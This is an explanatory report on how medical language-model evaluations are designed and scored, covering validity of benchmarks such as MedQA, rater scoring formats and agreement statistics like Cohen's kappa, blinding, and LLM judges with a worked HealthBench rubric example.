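| Questions (answers) | 53 (265) | 58 (290) | 44 (220) |
| Axes rated directly | Safety, accuracy, empathy | Safety, accuracy, empathy | Safety, accuracy, empathy |
| Instruments for information quality | DISCERN, EQIP, JAMA criteria, GQS | DISCERN, EQIP, JAMA criteria, GQS | DISCERN, EQIP, JAMA criteria, GQS |
| Readability | Six formulas | The same six formulas | The same six formulas |
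| Standard for accuracy | Guidelines, patient guidance, research and specialist judgement | A list of expected points for each question | Guideline-based answers, with credit for caution where guidelines differ |
| Some grounds for "unsafe" | Predicts survival as a certainty; causes excessive fear; doesn't say that AI can't replace a clinician's advice | Encourages unsuitable supplements; reassures vulnerable groups too much; plays down warning symptoms | Encourages high doses without supervision; omits urgent care for emergency symptoms |

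The four instruments are older tools for judging health information written by people. DISCERN has 16 questions about the reliability and quality of a text, and EQIP has 20 items on the quality of information for patients. The JAMA criteria check for an author, sources, a date and a disclosure of interests. The Global Quality Score (GQS) is a single overall rating from 1 to 5.

All three studies measured the same 13 outcomes. CHART probably isn't the reason, because it doesn't recommend any particular measures. The three teams all work at hospitals in China and published within about five weeks of one another, so they may have followed the same earlier papers. Three studies are also far too few to show what CHART's users do in general, and the medical library study that used CHART had no fixed standard for accuracy.

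Using the same axes also didn't make the results comparable. Raters classed 64 of the 265 answers about lung cancer as unsafe (24%), but only 20 of the 220 answers about vitamin D (9%). These rates don't show that chatbots are safer on vitamin D, because the two teams used different prompts, model versions and definitions of safety. The lung cancer team counted an otherwise excellent answer as unsafe if it didn't say that AI can't replace a clinician. The vitamin D team had no such rule, and it began every prompt by telling the chatbot to "clearly state when medical evaluation or urgent care is needed", something the safety axis rewarded.

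CHART did help readers see why the two percentages don't match, because the teams reported their definitions and prompts. If the teams had reported only a percentage labeled "safety", a reader could easily have ranked the two topics by risk. The vitamin D team warns that differences in questions, raters and definitions of safety limit comparisons with other studies.

### Whether a score measures what its name says

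Even if every team used identical definitions, the scores could be misleading because a test may not measure the quality, or construct, that it is supposed to measure. The degree to which it does is called its construct validity. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities such as intelligence and depression, which nobody can measure directly.

On the JAMA criteria, the chatbots' median scores ranged from 1.0 to 2.8 out of 4 in the lung cancer study and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the vitamin D study. The criteria were written for websites, where a missing author or date is a warning sign, but chatbots seldom name an author for an answer. The scores show that users can't easily trace where the advice came from, but they are little help in judging whether it is correct.

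Readability formulas have a similar weakness. One of the six, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level is calculated from the average length of sentences and words. A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 8, which corresponds to the eighth grade of an American school. Shuffling the words within every sentence would make the text impossible to understand but leave the score unchanged. If a model writes advice for parents, asking some of them to explain it in their own words would be a better test of whether they understood it.

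Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, applied the idea to MedQA, the benchmark of licensing exam questions. They describe three kinds of evidence that a benchmark should have:

- **Criterion validity:** scores predict something that matters outside the test, such as correct diagnoses of real patients.
- **Content validity:** the questions cover the whole subject in reasonable proportions.
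- **Construct validity in the narrow sense:** models differ in their scores because they differ in the skill being tested, and not for some other reason.

To test criterion validity, one study took the correct answer to each MedQA question, a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten notes from a large hospital system in which a doctor had recorded the same drug or diagnosis in a patient's plan. It then compared seven models on the questions and the matched cases. GPT-4 got 71% of the questions right but only 28% of the cases, dropping from second place to sixth. Llama 3 got 54% of the questions and 48% of the cases, rising from sixth place to first.

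These models are now old, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which makes its low score hard to interpret. The matching was also rough, because two patients with pneumonia can have very different notes and only the exam offered answer options. The rankings are still a good reason not to treat an exam score as a measure of clinical skill.

Alaa and colleagues also calculated how often a model was right on real cases when it had been right on the matching exam question. For GPT-4 this was 29%, hardly better than its overall 28%, and they conclude that exam success doesn't strongly predict success in practice. Their own figures suggest a more mixed picture. A model called JSL MedLlama got 61% of the exam questions right and 37% of the real cases. Its accuracy was 49% on cases that matched a question it had answered correctly. If all these figures cover the same cases, its accuracy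 on the remaining cases was

(0.37 − 0.61 × 0.49) / 0.39 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

The difference between 49% and 18% is large, so the exam did predict something for this model. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 29% and 26%. An exam can be informative about one model and almost useless for another, which is a reason to retest validity as models change.

MedQA also had proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment than the hospital notes, and its patient descriptions contained far fewer medical concepts. Psychologists call this construct underrepresentation, meaning that a test covers too little of the skill. The opposite threat is construct-irrelevant variance, when something other than the skill affects the scores.

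García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, looked for both threats in newer models, using the January 2026 exams that Spanish doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists take to enter specialty training. The best score was 94.8%, and all 12 model configurations answered the same 81% of questions correctly, so the exams could barely separate the strongest models. How hard a question was for people correlated only moderately with how hard it was for the models (0.40). The correlation was 0.63 in a simulation where the models found the same questions hard as people did but were uniformly better.

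They also found that always choosing the longest option would score 34.6% on these four-option questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Clues like this are a classic source of irrelevant variance, but there was no clear sign that the models benefited from them. These results don't make the exams bad tests for the human candidates they were designed for, but a model may reach the right answer in a different way, for example by remembering similar questions from its training data.

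The gap can be even wider when patients use the model themselves. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial in which models identified the right condition 95% of the time when they received a complete description written by doctors. When members of the public used the same models for help, the figure fell to 34%, no better than for people without an LLM. Raman and colleagues split the loss into three parts:

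| Change in the test | Accuracy afterwards | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete questions written by doctors | 95% | |
| Questions written by the public | 83% | 12 |
| A conversation instead of a single question | 64% | 19 |
| The user, not the model, gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

A better benchmark could capture the first two losses, since researchers can collect realistic questions and conversations, but not the third, which depends on what people do with the advice. This split comes from one trial and might differ in others, but it shows why evaluators need to take care with an axis such as "usefulness". In another trial that Raman and colleagues describe, health workers rated notes written with an LLM's help more favourably, but the LLM did not help them test the patients who needed it for conditions such as malaria.

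Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark developers publish a short card stating who wrote the questions, whether the cases contain all the necessary information, whether the test is a single question or a conversation, and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. A hospital could then mark which of these conditions hold there. Adding the card to a reporting guideline would take little work, and it is clearly needed. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 LLM benchmarks from all fields, found that only about half of the papers discussed validity and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

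### Should every study use the same axes?

A common minimum set of axes would make studies easier to compare. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models in Health Care* reports that researchers rarely use validated tools and that the lack of a shared framework hinders comparison. A common set would also allow meta-analysis, whereas Matsuoka and colleagues could only describe their 247 studies. Fifty small studies that measured potential harm in the same way could together reveal a risk that none could detect alone.

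Requiring every study to report the same readability formula would also make selective reporting harder. In the vitamin D study, ChatGPT's answers were the easiest to read on four of the six formulas, and Gemini's were on the other two. That team reported all six, but a less careful team, or one that favoured a particular chatbot, could have calculated all six and published only one, and so chosen which chatbot came first.

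Yang and colleagues doubt that a universal standard could work. They divided their 71 studies into 26 on clinical work and 45 on public health, which included patient education, and found that the two groups emphasised different qualities. Four clinical studies and two public health studies checked whether answers contradicted themselves. Whether answers were easy to understand was assessed in 27% of the clinical studies and 44% of the public health studies.

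These differences show what researchers have chosen to measure, which isn't necessarily what they should measure. Only two of the 26 clinical studies assessed potential harm, compared with ten of the 45 public health studies. Harm matters at least as much when a doctor is choosing a treatment, so the low clinical figure supports making a harm axis compulsory.

A more convincing objection is that harm takes different forms in different tasks, so raters need different instructions to recognise it. In the three CHART studies, each team wrote a sensible definition of "unsafe" for its own topic, so the percentages measured different things.

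A fixed list could also miss new kinds of failure. Most of the studies behind QUEST and the six indicators judged a single written answer. Some newer systems are agents, which carry out a series of steps using tools such as a hospital's booking software. An agent could write a perfect final message after cancelling the wrong patient's appointment. Yang and colleagues suggest that evaluations of agents may also need to cover planning, the actions taken and recovery from errors, all of which a list written in 2023 would probably have left out.

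Finally, agreeing on a standard measure can spread a poor one. If every chatbot study reported scores on the JAMA criteria, the scores would be comparable, but readers still wouldn't know which chatbot gave better advice.

### A small core with additions for each task

As with reporting items, the obvious compromise is for every study to measure a small core, plus further axes for its task. Clinical trials that use core outcome sets already work this way. Developers of these sets usually first list the outcomes that earlier trials measured. They add others from interviews with patients and merge those that overlap. Patients, clinicians and researchers then rate the importance of each outcome, often in several rounds, and agree on a final list at a meeting.

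For medical LLMs, Tam and colleagues and Yang and colleagues have largely done the first step by cataloguing the axes from more than 200 studies, though some studies may appear in both reviews. But these catalogues include only what researchers thought to measure. Patients would probably add something, as they did when they taught OMERACT's arthritis researchers how much fatigue mattered. People who use chatbots might care most whether the advice made them put off seeing a doctor, which isn't one of QUEST's 17 dimensions.

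A reasonable core for free-text answers would have three axes:

- **Correctness:** the share of answers with no factual error or conflict with a named reference standard, with the two kinds of problem counted separately.
- **Important omissions:** the share of answers that leave out something the reference standard marks as essential.
- **Potential harm:** how likely an answer is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be, rated separately as in the Med-PaLM study.

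Omissions need their own axis because existing frameworks classify them differently. QUEST lists them under accuracy, and Yang and colleagues put insufficient information under completeness. If some teams count a missing allergy as an error and others don't, their accuracy scores can't be compared.

Everything else could depend on the task. Studies of advice for patients would add understandability and perhaps empathy, studies of summaries would add faithfulness to the source, and studies of agents would add the actions taken. Calibration would be worth adding wherever a doctor has to decide which outputs to check. Some benchmarks use even more specific measures, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, which has separate criteria for each conversation. That makes the scoring more precise but leaves fewer criteria that other teams can reuse.

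The core should also be short to limit the raters' work. Rating 300 answers on three axes takes each rater 900 judgements, and QUEST's 17 dimensions would take 5,100. Tired raters may become less careful, and a team that lacks the resources for the full list will probably leave out the axes that take the most expert time, such as harm.

Each task would still need its own examples of harm, but all tasks could share one severity scale. "Severe", for instance, could always mean that an answer might plausibly lead to death or permanent injury, whether through a missed allergy or bad advice about chest pain. Harm rates for lung cancer and vitamin D still wouldn't be directly comparable, because the questions differ in risk, but two teams studying the same topic could compare their results, which they often can't do now.

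Researchers would need to test the three axes before anyone made them compulsory. They could start with systems already used in hospitals, and check whether the summaries that raters marked as potentially harmful were the ones that later led to medication errors or readmissions. If they weren't, the harm axis would need a better definition, even if many teams had agreed to use it.

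## Human scoring rules and agreement between raters

Two teams that define harm the same way can still report different harm rates if one asks its raters for a yes or no and the other asks for a score from 1 to 5. They can also get different rates from identical ratings if they combine the ratings differently.

### Ways to score free text

Raters usually score free text in one of five ways.

| Format | What it captures | What it loses | What the report must state |
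|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judgement | Whether an answer meets a standard | How far it exceeds or misses the standard | What earns a "yes", and what unsure raters did |
| Five-point scale | Degrees of quality | The reason for the score | The meaning of every point, and any threshold for an acceptable score |
| Pairwise preference | Small differences between two answers | Whether either answer is good enough | The question raters answered, and how the team handled ties |
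| Error count | Specific mistakes | The severity of each mistake, unless raters grade it | What counts as one error, and how long the answers were |
| Rubric | Points that matter for a particular question | Anything its writers didn't list | Every criterion, its weight and how the points combine |

For all five, readers also need the instructions that raters received and the number of missing scores.

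A yes-or-no judgement is quick, but it can group different failures together. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had physicians mark LLM answers as correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. "Incorrect" covered both unsafe statements and answers that were too vague to assess. That is reasonable for an exam, but a model that is often vague could get the same score as one that is often dangerous, even though the dangerous one is more worrying.

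A five-point scale only works if raters use the points in the same way, so each point needs an anchor, a written description of what earns it. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care, a 1 for medical validity meant incorrect or unfounded information that could mislead or harm the patient. A 2 meant that the response lacked a sufficient medical basis and left out something important or explained it inappropriately. If the raters had seen only the labels "very poor" and "poor", they would have had to decide for themselves how the two scores differed. Some of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed reported that raters interpreted criteria differently or struggled to tell neighbouring points apart.

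In the same review, 24 studies used five-point scales, and 23 used rubrics that the researchers had written for the purpose. Other studies used scales with 3, 4, 6, 10 or 12 points. Only two studies relied on a validated instrument alone.

Pairwise preference can separate two answers that would get the same score, but the preferred answer may still be unsafe. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used data from a platform where clinicians choose between two anonymous answers and rate each from −2 to +2 on several qualities. In 5,162 comparisons, clinicians preferred the answer they had rated as more harmful only 4% of the time, but in another 42% they had given both answers the same harmlessness rating.

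Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but their figures support a milder claim. Clinicians rarely chose the more dangerous answer, but they often chose between two answers they considered equally safe or equally dangerous. A win rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so a team that reports preferences should also report how many answers were unsafe. The paper's comparison of whole models is weaker evidence, because the models didn't all answer the same questions.

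Length, clarity and completeness together predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three surface features, but completeness is more than a surface feature if the missing detail is an allergy.

Scoring rules should also cover ties. Clinicians could choose a tie in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), but not in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*. Suppose raters see no difference in 40 of 100 pairs, prefer Model A in 36 and prefer Model B in 24. Model A wins 60% of the decided pairs but only 36% of all pairs. If raters had to pick a model and chose at random in the 40 tied pairs, Model A would win about 56% of all pairs.

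Error counts are the most useful format for developers because they show what to fix. But they favour short answers, which have less room for mistakes, and a tenfold overdose counts the same as a misspelt drug name. Dividing the count by the number of words or statements corrects for length, and grading each error's severity distinguishes serious errors from minor ones.

Rubrics can use weights to reflect how serious an error is. In OpenAI's HealthBench, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Weights also determine how much an answer's strengths can offset a dangerous error. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for the right diagnosis, 5 for a clear explanation and −10 for a dangerous dose. An answer with all three scores 5, the same as a clear and harmless answer that misses the diagnosis. If a team thinks that clarity can't compensate for a dangerous dose, it should fail every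 answer that contains one and report that rule.

### How the scoring rule can decide the winner

Suppose two models answer the same five questions, and a clinician scores each answer from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (excellent). Model A scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1. Model B scores 4 every time.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 4.2 | 4.0 | A |
| Median score | 5 | 4 | A |
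| Share of answers scoring 5 | 80% | 0% | A |
| Questions on which the model has the better answer | 4 | 1 | A |
| Share of answers scoring 4 or 5 | 80% | 100% | B |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | B |

A team should choose its main scoring rule before seeing the scores, because afterwards it could pick whichever rule makes its preferred model win. The choice depends on how people will use the model. A specialist who wants ideas and will recognise a bad one may prefer Model A, but a patient asking alone at home is better off with Model B.

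In QUEST, Tam and colleagues recommend the mean or median for each dimension. Model A does better on both, and the median does not show the dangerous answer. Reporting how many answers received each score takes only five numbers per model and lets readers apply a different rule.

Missing scores can also change the result. If the clinician abstains on Model A's last answer because it concerns another specialty, and the team drops that answer, A's mean rises from 4.2 to the maximum of 5. This risk is realistic because physicians are more likely to abstain on difficult questions. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Authors should report missing scores for each model and check whether the ranking would hold if the unscored answers had received low scores.

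The rating format changed some rankings in *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*. Six raters scored answers from six models to 50 questions about heart disease and also chose a favourite model for each question. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o took the top three places by both measures. DeepSeek came fourth by mean score, at 3.79 out of 5, but last by preference, with 9 of 300 votes. These results are consistent because a model that is usually third best gets decent scores but few votes.

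### Choosing raters

Most panels are small and consist of clinicians from one specialty. The table combines the clinical and public health studies in the review by Yang and colleagues.

| Panel | 1–2 raters | 3–5 raters | 6 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians from one specialty | 20 | 17 | 14 | 51 |
| Clinicians from several specialties | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Clinicians and others, such as patients or students | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
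| No clinicians | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Not clearly reported | | | | 3 |
| All studies | 22 | 25 | 21 | 71 |

About two-thirds of the studies had five raters or fewer, and almost a third had only one or two. A single rater gives no information about agreement, and two raters can't form a majority when they disagree. Tam and colleagues found that panels were smallest where mistakes could matter most, with a median of two raters for clinical decision support and four for patient education, probably because specialists are expensive and hard to recruit. Tam and colleagues recommend six raters for clinical uses.

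Adding raters doesn't help if they are unsuited to the axis they score. Yang and colleagues criticise studies in which clinicians judged whether patients would understand an answer or find it empathetic. Two of the studies above divided the work more sensibly. In the end-of-life study, people from outside healthcare rated only empathy, while professionals rated both empathy and medical validity. In the custom GPT study, on the heart disease cardiac amyloidosis, cardiologists rated accuracy and completeness, while non-specialists rated whether an answer addressed the question and would be useful in practice.

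Patients and doctors sometimes rate systems similarly. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, both groups most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Google Search last. Ratings from both groups are still useful, because patients may miss a wrong dose and doctors may not notice that an explanation is confusing.

Authors should also state whether the raters had a stake in the result. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medicines, the raters were also authors of the paper, which is common and often practical.

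### Blinding

Raters who know which answers came from an AI may judge them differently. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes an experiment that varied the stated author of medical advice. People rated advice labelled "AI" a little over a quarter of a standard deviation lower for reliability and empathy than advice labelled "human". The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

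Most studies either don't blind their raters or don't say whether they did. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 41 (29%) reported blinding, 20 (14%) were unblinded and 80 (56%) didn't say. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, a 2026 review of 24 studies, found that six reported full blinding and four reported partial blinding.

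Hiding the model's name may not be enough to blind raters. In the study of questions about medicines, all three raters could reliably tell ChatGPT's answers from the physicians', although they were formally blinded. Researchers can check blinding by asking raters to guess the source of each answer and reporting how often they were right.

*AI in the Hot Seat* went further in blinding its 30 raters, who believed they were comparing 12 junior doctors when seven of the 12 were LLMs. A cardiologist edited the LLMs' answers to match the doctors' style, removing disclaimers and conversational filler but leaving the clinical content unchanged. The editing makes the blinding more convincing but changes what the raters assess. The earlier lung cancer study counted answers without a disclaimer as unsafe, so the same editing could have changed its ratings from safe to unsafe. Authors who edit answers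 should publish both versions.

Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, found no effect of blinding on ratings of LLM responses. Five physicians rated 75 responses knowing which model wrote them and another 75 without knowing. The median rating was 4 out of 5 both times. But the two sets of responses answered different questions, and the physicians themselves had questioned the models only in the unblinded stage. Either difference could have hidden an effect, so the study is not a good reason to skip blinding.

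### Cohen's kappa and its paradox

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of answers on which two raters agree. Some of that agreement could be chance, especially if both raters choose the same category most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, *p*<sub>e</sub>, is how often the raters would agree if each used "safe" and "unsafe" at their actual rates but independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

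Suppose two raters judge 100 responses:

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92 of 100 responses, so the observed agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, is 0.92. Each rater calls 94% of responses safe and 6% unsafe, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>, is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29, which most researchers would consider poor or fair.

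If the raters had agreed on 46 safe responses and 46 unsafe ones, and split on the same eight, kappa would have been 0.84. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that the paradox of low kappa despite high agreement arises when nearly all cases fall into one category. It is probably common in studies of medical LLMs, since most answers are safe.

Some researchers therefore prefer other statistics. PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, is 2*p*<sub>o</sub> − 1, which gives 0.84 here. Another statistic, AC1, gives 0.91. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that AC1 can stay close to the observed agreement even when kappa is negative. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* adds the criticism that kappa is calculated as if raters were always guessing, when they may both call most cases safe because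 most cases are safe.

These criticisms are fair, but the low kappa in this example is still a useful warning. Of the ten responses that at least one rater called unsafe, the raters agreed on only two. Reporting only the AC1 of 0.91 would hide this. The best solution is to publish the four counts in the table, so readers can calculate any of these statistics. They could also see that kappa is very uncertain here, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.65, because there are so few unsafe responses.

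The low kappa also makes the rule for settling disagreements between raters more important. The unsafe rate is 2% if both raters must call a response unsafe, 10% if one is enough, and 6% if the two raters' rates are averaged. If one paper reports "6% unsafe" and another "2% unsafe" without stating their rules, readers can't tell whether one model's unsafe rate is three times the other's or both papers scored the same model with the same ratings.

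Many teams settle disagreements between raters by discussion. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, two reviewers scored 6,600 responses independently and then discussed their differences until they agreed. Teams that do this should calculate agreement from the scores given before the discussion, because the scores always match afterwards.

QUEST recommends training raters beforehand, then revising the instructions and repeating the ratings until agreement reaches a target, such as a kappa of 0.7. Training on practice answers is a good idea, but a fixed target is riskier, since the two raters above would miss it despite agreeing on 92% of responses. Repeated rounds may also teach raters to give the same score without making the score more accurate. Authors should report how many rounds they needed and the agreement in the first round.

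### Other measures of agreement

Plain kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as just as far apart as a 1 and a 5, so it suits categories but not rating scales. Three alternatives handle scales better:

| Statistic | When it fits | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Two raters using an ordered scale | The weights |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Two or more raters whose scores the team treats as numbers | Whether it describes one rater or the panel's average, and whether consistent strictness counts as disagreement |
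| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, including when some scores are missing | How it measures the distance between scores |

Weighted kappa with the common quadratic weights counts a four-point gap 16 times as heavily as a one-point gap. The bilingual study used plain kappa for accuracy, which it scored in categories, and weighted kappa for its ordered scales, such as understandability. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>, where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance.

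An ICC can look very different depending on whether it describes one rater or the average of a panel. For the five clinicians in the study of connective tissue diseases, it was 0.109 for a single rating and 0.379 for the average of all five. These figures are consistent with each other, because the reliability of an average of *k* raters is

*k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC).

By the same formula, the study would have needed about 25 clinicians to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. A team could use a small pilot to estimate how many raters its own task needs before recruiting them.

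However, the ICC can be low even when raters mostly agree. It compares differences between raters with differences between the things they rate, so it falls when everything gets a similar score. *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) gives an example from language testing. Raters gave nearly all the texts by native speakers high scores, and the ICC was only 0.14 despite substantial agreement. The connective tissue study may have had a similar problem, because its average ratings for medical correctness were all between 1.23 and 1.98.

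Many teams report no agreement statistic. In the review of diabetes materials, ten of the 24 studies gave one, and another five only described a process such as discussion. Of the 142 studies Tam and colleagues reviewed, five used Cohen's kappa and three used an intraclass correlation coefficient.

### How much physicians disagree about LLM answers

Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians independently mark 1,000 answers that five LLMs gave to 200 questions from German medical flashcards. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers (mean kappa was 0.61). The physicians could see a reference answer, which probably helped them agree, but they hadn't practised marking together. They agreed much less about how difficult each question was (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21).

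The gap between percentage agreement and kappa was widest for the two weakest models, which got 13.6% and 16.6% of the answers right. This is the same paradox as in the safety example, except that here most answers were wrong instead of safe.

Two physicians marked each of a further 3,600 questions in the benchmark. If they didn't produce a majority on every answer, a tenth physician rated the answers too. This physician decided 2,537 of the 18,000 labels, or about 14%. Readers should know when a single tie-breaker has this much influence. Across the whole benchmark, 374 answers still had no majority, and the team left them out when it calculated the models' accuracy.

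Physicians disagreed more in HealthBench, where they judged whether responses in health conversations met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since 77% of all judgements were positive, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37. The lower figure is plausible because deciding whether a response gives enough context is harder than comparing a short answer with a flashcard. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) also found that agreement depends on the task. Physicians agreed on 67% of scores for one set of diagnostic cases and 92% for another.

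Borgohain and Mariathas then found that differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so removing unusually harsh or lenient raters would hardly improve agreement. The criterion being judged explained 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to inconsistent judgement of particular cases, but this overstates the inconsistency. Their statistical model has no term for the quality of each response, so the 81.8% also includes ordinary differences between good and bad responses.

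Their most useful result concerns the prompts. Other physicians had already labelled many of these by type of uncertainty:

| Type of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing information in a question was associated with about twice as much disagreement between raters, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Evaluators could therefore reduce some disagreement by writing clearer questions, although the labels for these two factors explained only about 3% of the variation.

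The result for medical uncertainty is surprising. The physicians were judging whether a response met a criterion, so the result doesn't show that they agree about what to do when the evidence is unclear. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently could easily agree that a response should mention both options.

### Noise or clinical uncertainty

Averaging scores from enough raters reduces the effect of random mistakes, such as a tired rater overlooking a wrong dose, but it hides disagreement when raters have good reasons to differ. If a surgeon gives an answer 5 because the operation it recommends could cure the patient, and a geriatrician gives it 1 because the patient is too frail for surgery, the average of 3 matches neither opinion. It also makes the answer look mediocre when the experts actually disagree about it.

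A team can find out which kind of disagreement it has by having raters rescore some of the same answers a few weeks later. If a rater contradicts their own earlier score, the difference is probably noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which, for atypia (a borderline category of abnormal cells), pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of its disagreement is noise. When raters repeat their own scores but disagree with each other, asking for their reasons can show whether the question lacked information or the medicine is unsettled.

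Authors can report a clear result without resolving every dispute. For the 100 responses above, they could write that both raters considered 90% safe and 2% unsafe, and that they disagreed about the other 8%. This is almost as short as a single percentage, which would hide the disagreement. Publishing each rater's scores, without names, would also let other researchers combine them differently.

If a team needs a single figure for harm, it is cautious to count an answer as unsafe when any rater calls it unsafe, because missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. But this rule becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each rater independently has a 4% chance of wrongly calling a safe answer unsafe, a panel of two will flag about 8% of safe answers and a panel of ten about 34%. A shared scoring rule would therefore also have to fix the number of raters, or require a set proportion of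 them to agree.

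## Automated scoring and language models as judges

Expert raters are slow and expensive, so many teams use software for some or all of the scoring. Software can score thousands of responses in an afternoon, but if it makes systematic errors, a larger test will make the result look more precise without correcting them.

### Scores based on similar wording

BLEU and ROUGE both count word sequences shared with a reference text, but BLEU mainly measures how much of the output appears in the reference, while ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Suppose a radiologist writes "There is no evidence of pulmonary embolism on this scan", and a model's summary repeats the sentence without the word "no", reversing its meaning. The summary scores 0.95 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, and 0.72 on BLEU, which counts sequences of up to four words. A correct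 paraphrase, "The images rule out a clot in the lungs", scores 0 on both.

BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead of their spellings. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The software then pairs each word with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarities. BERTScore gives the sentence about the clot some credit, but it barely penalises the missing "no", because every other word still has a near-identical match. McKinney and colleagues warn that such metrics can also be insensitive to numbers and names, so a summary that states ten times the correct dose may score only slightly lower.

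### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge can follow an instruction to look for contradictions, so it has a better chance of catching the missing "no". The process usually has five steps:

1. The tested model writes a response.
2. The team supplies a standard, such as a reference answer or a rubric.
3. Software combines the question, the response and the standard into a judging prompt, which might ask "Does the summary contradict the report? Answer yes or no."
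4. The judge returns a verdict, which can be a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two responses.
5. Software combines the verdicts into a score for each response, and then for each model.

A change at any step can change the result, even if the judge stays the same. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), for example, a conversation needed at least 10 of 12 points to count as "Strong", but counted as "Weak" regardless of points if the tested model had actively endorsed harmful content. Without the second rule, some "Weak" conversations could have counted as "Strong".

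### How HealthBench scores a response

OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, is probably the best-known medical benchmark that uses an LLM judge. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. For each conversation, doctors wrote criteria for what a response should include or avoid, and gave each criterion positive or negative points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then checks the response against one criterion at a time.

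In an invented example, a woman who is eight months pregnant asks a model whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The model tells her in plain language to avoid ibuprofen and take paracetamol instead, but it recommends 1 gram every three hours, which is 8 grams a day, twice the usual limit.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | +10 | Yes | 10 |
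| Says which symptoms need urgent care | +7 | No | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −9 | Yes | −9 |
| Total | | | 9 |

The score is the total divided by the highest possible total, which is the sum of the positive points. Here it is 9/25, or 36%. A response that met only the last criterion would score −36%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the software includes negative scores when it averages across conversations, and only the final average has to lie between 0% and 100%.

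Without the physicians' criterion about unsafe doses, the same response would have scored 18/25, or 72%. Even a judge that applied every other criterion correctly could have missed the overdose.

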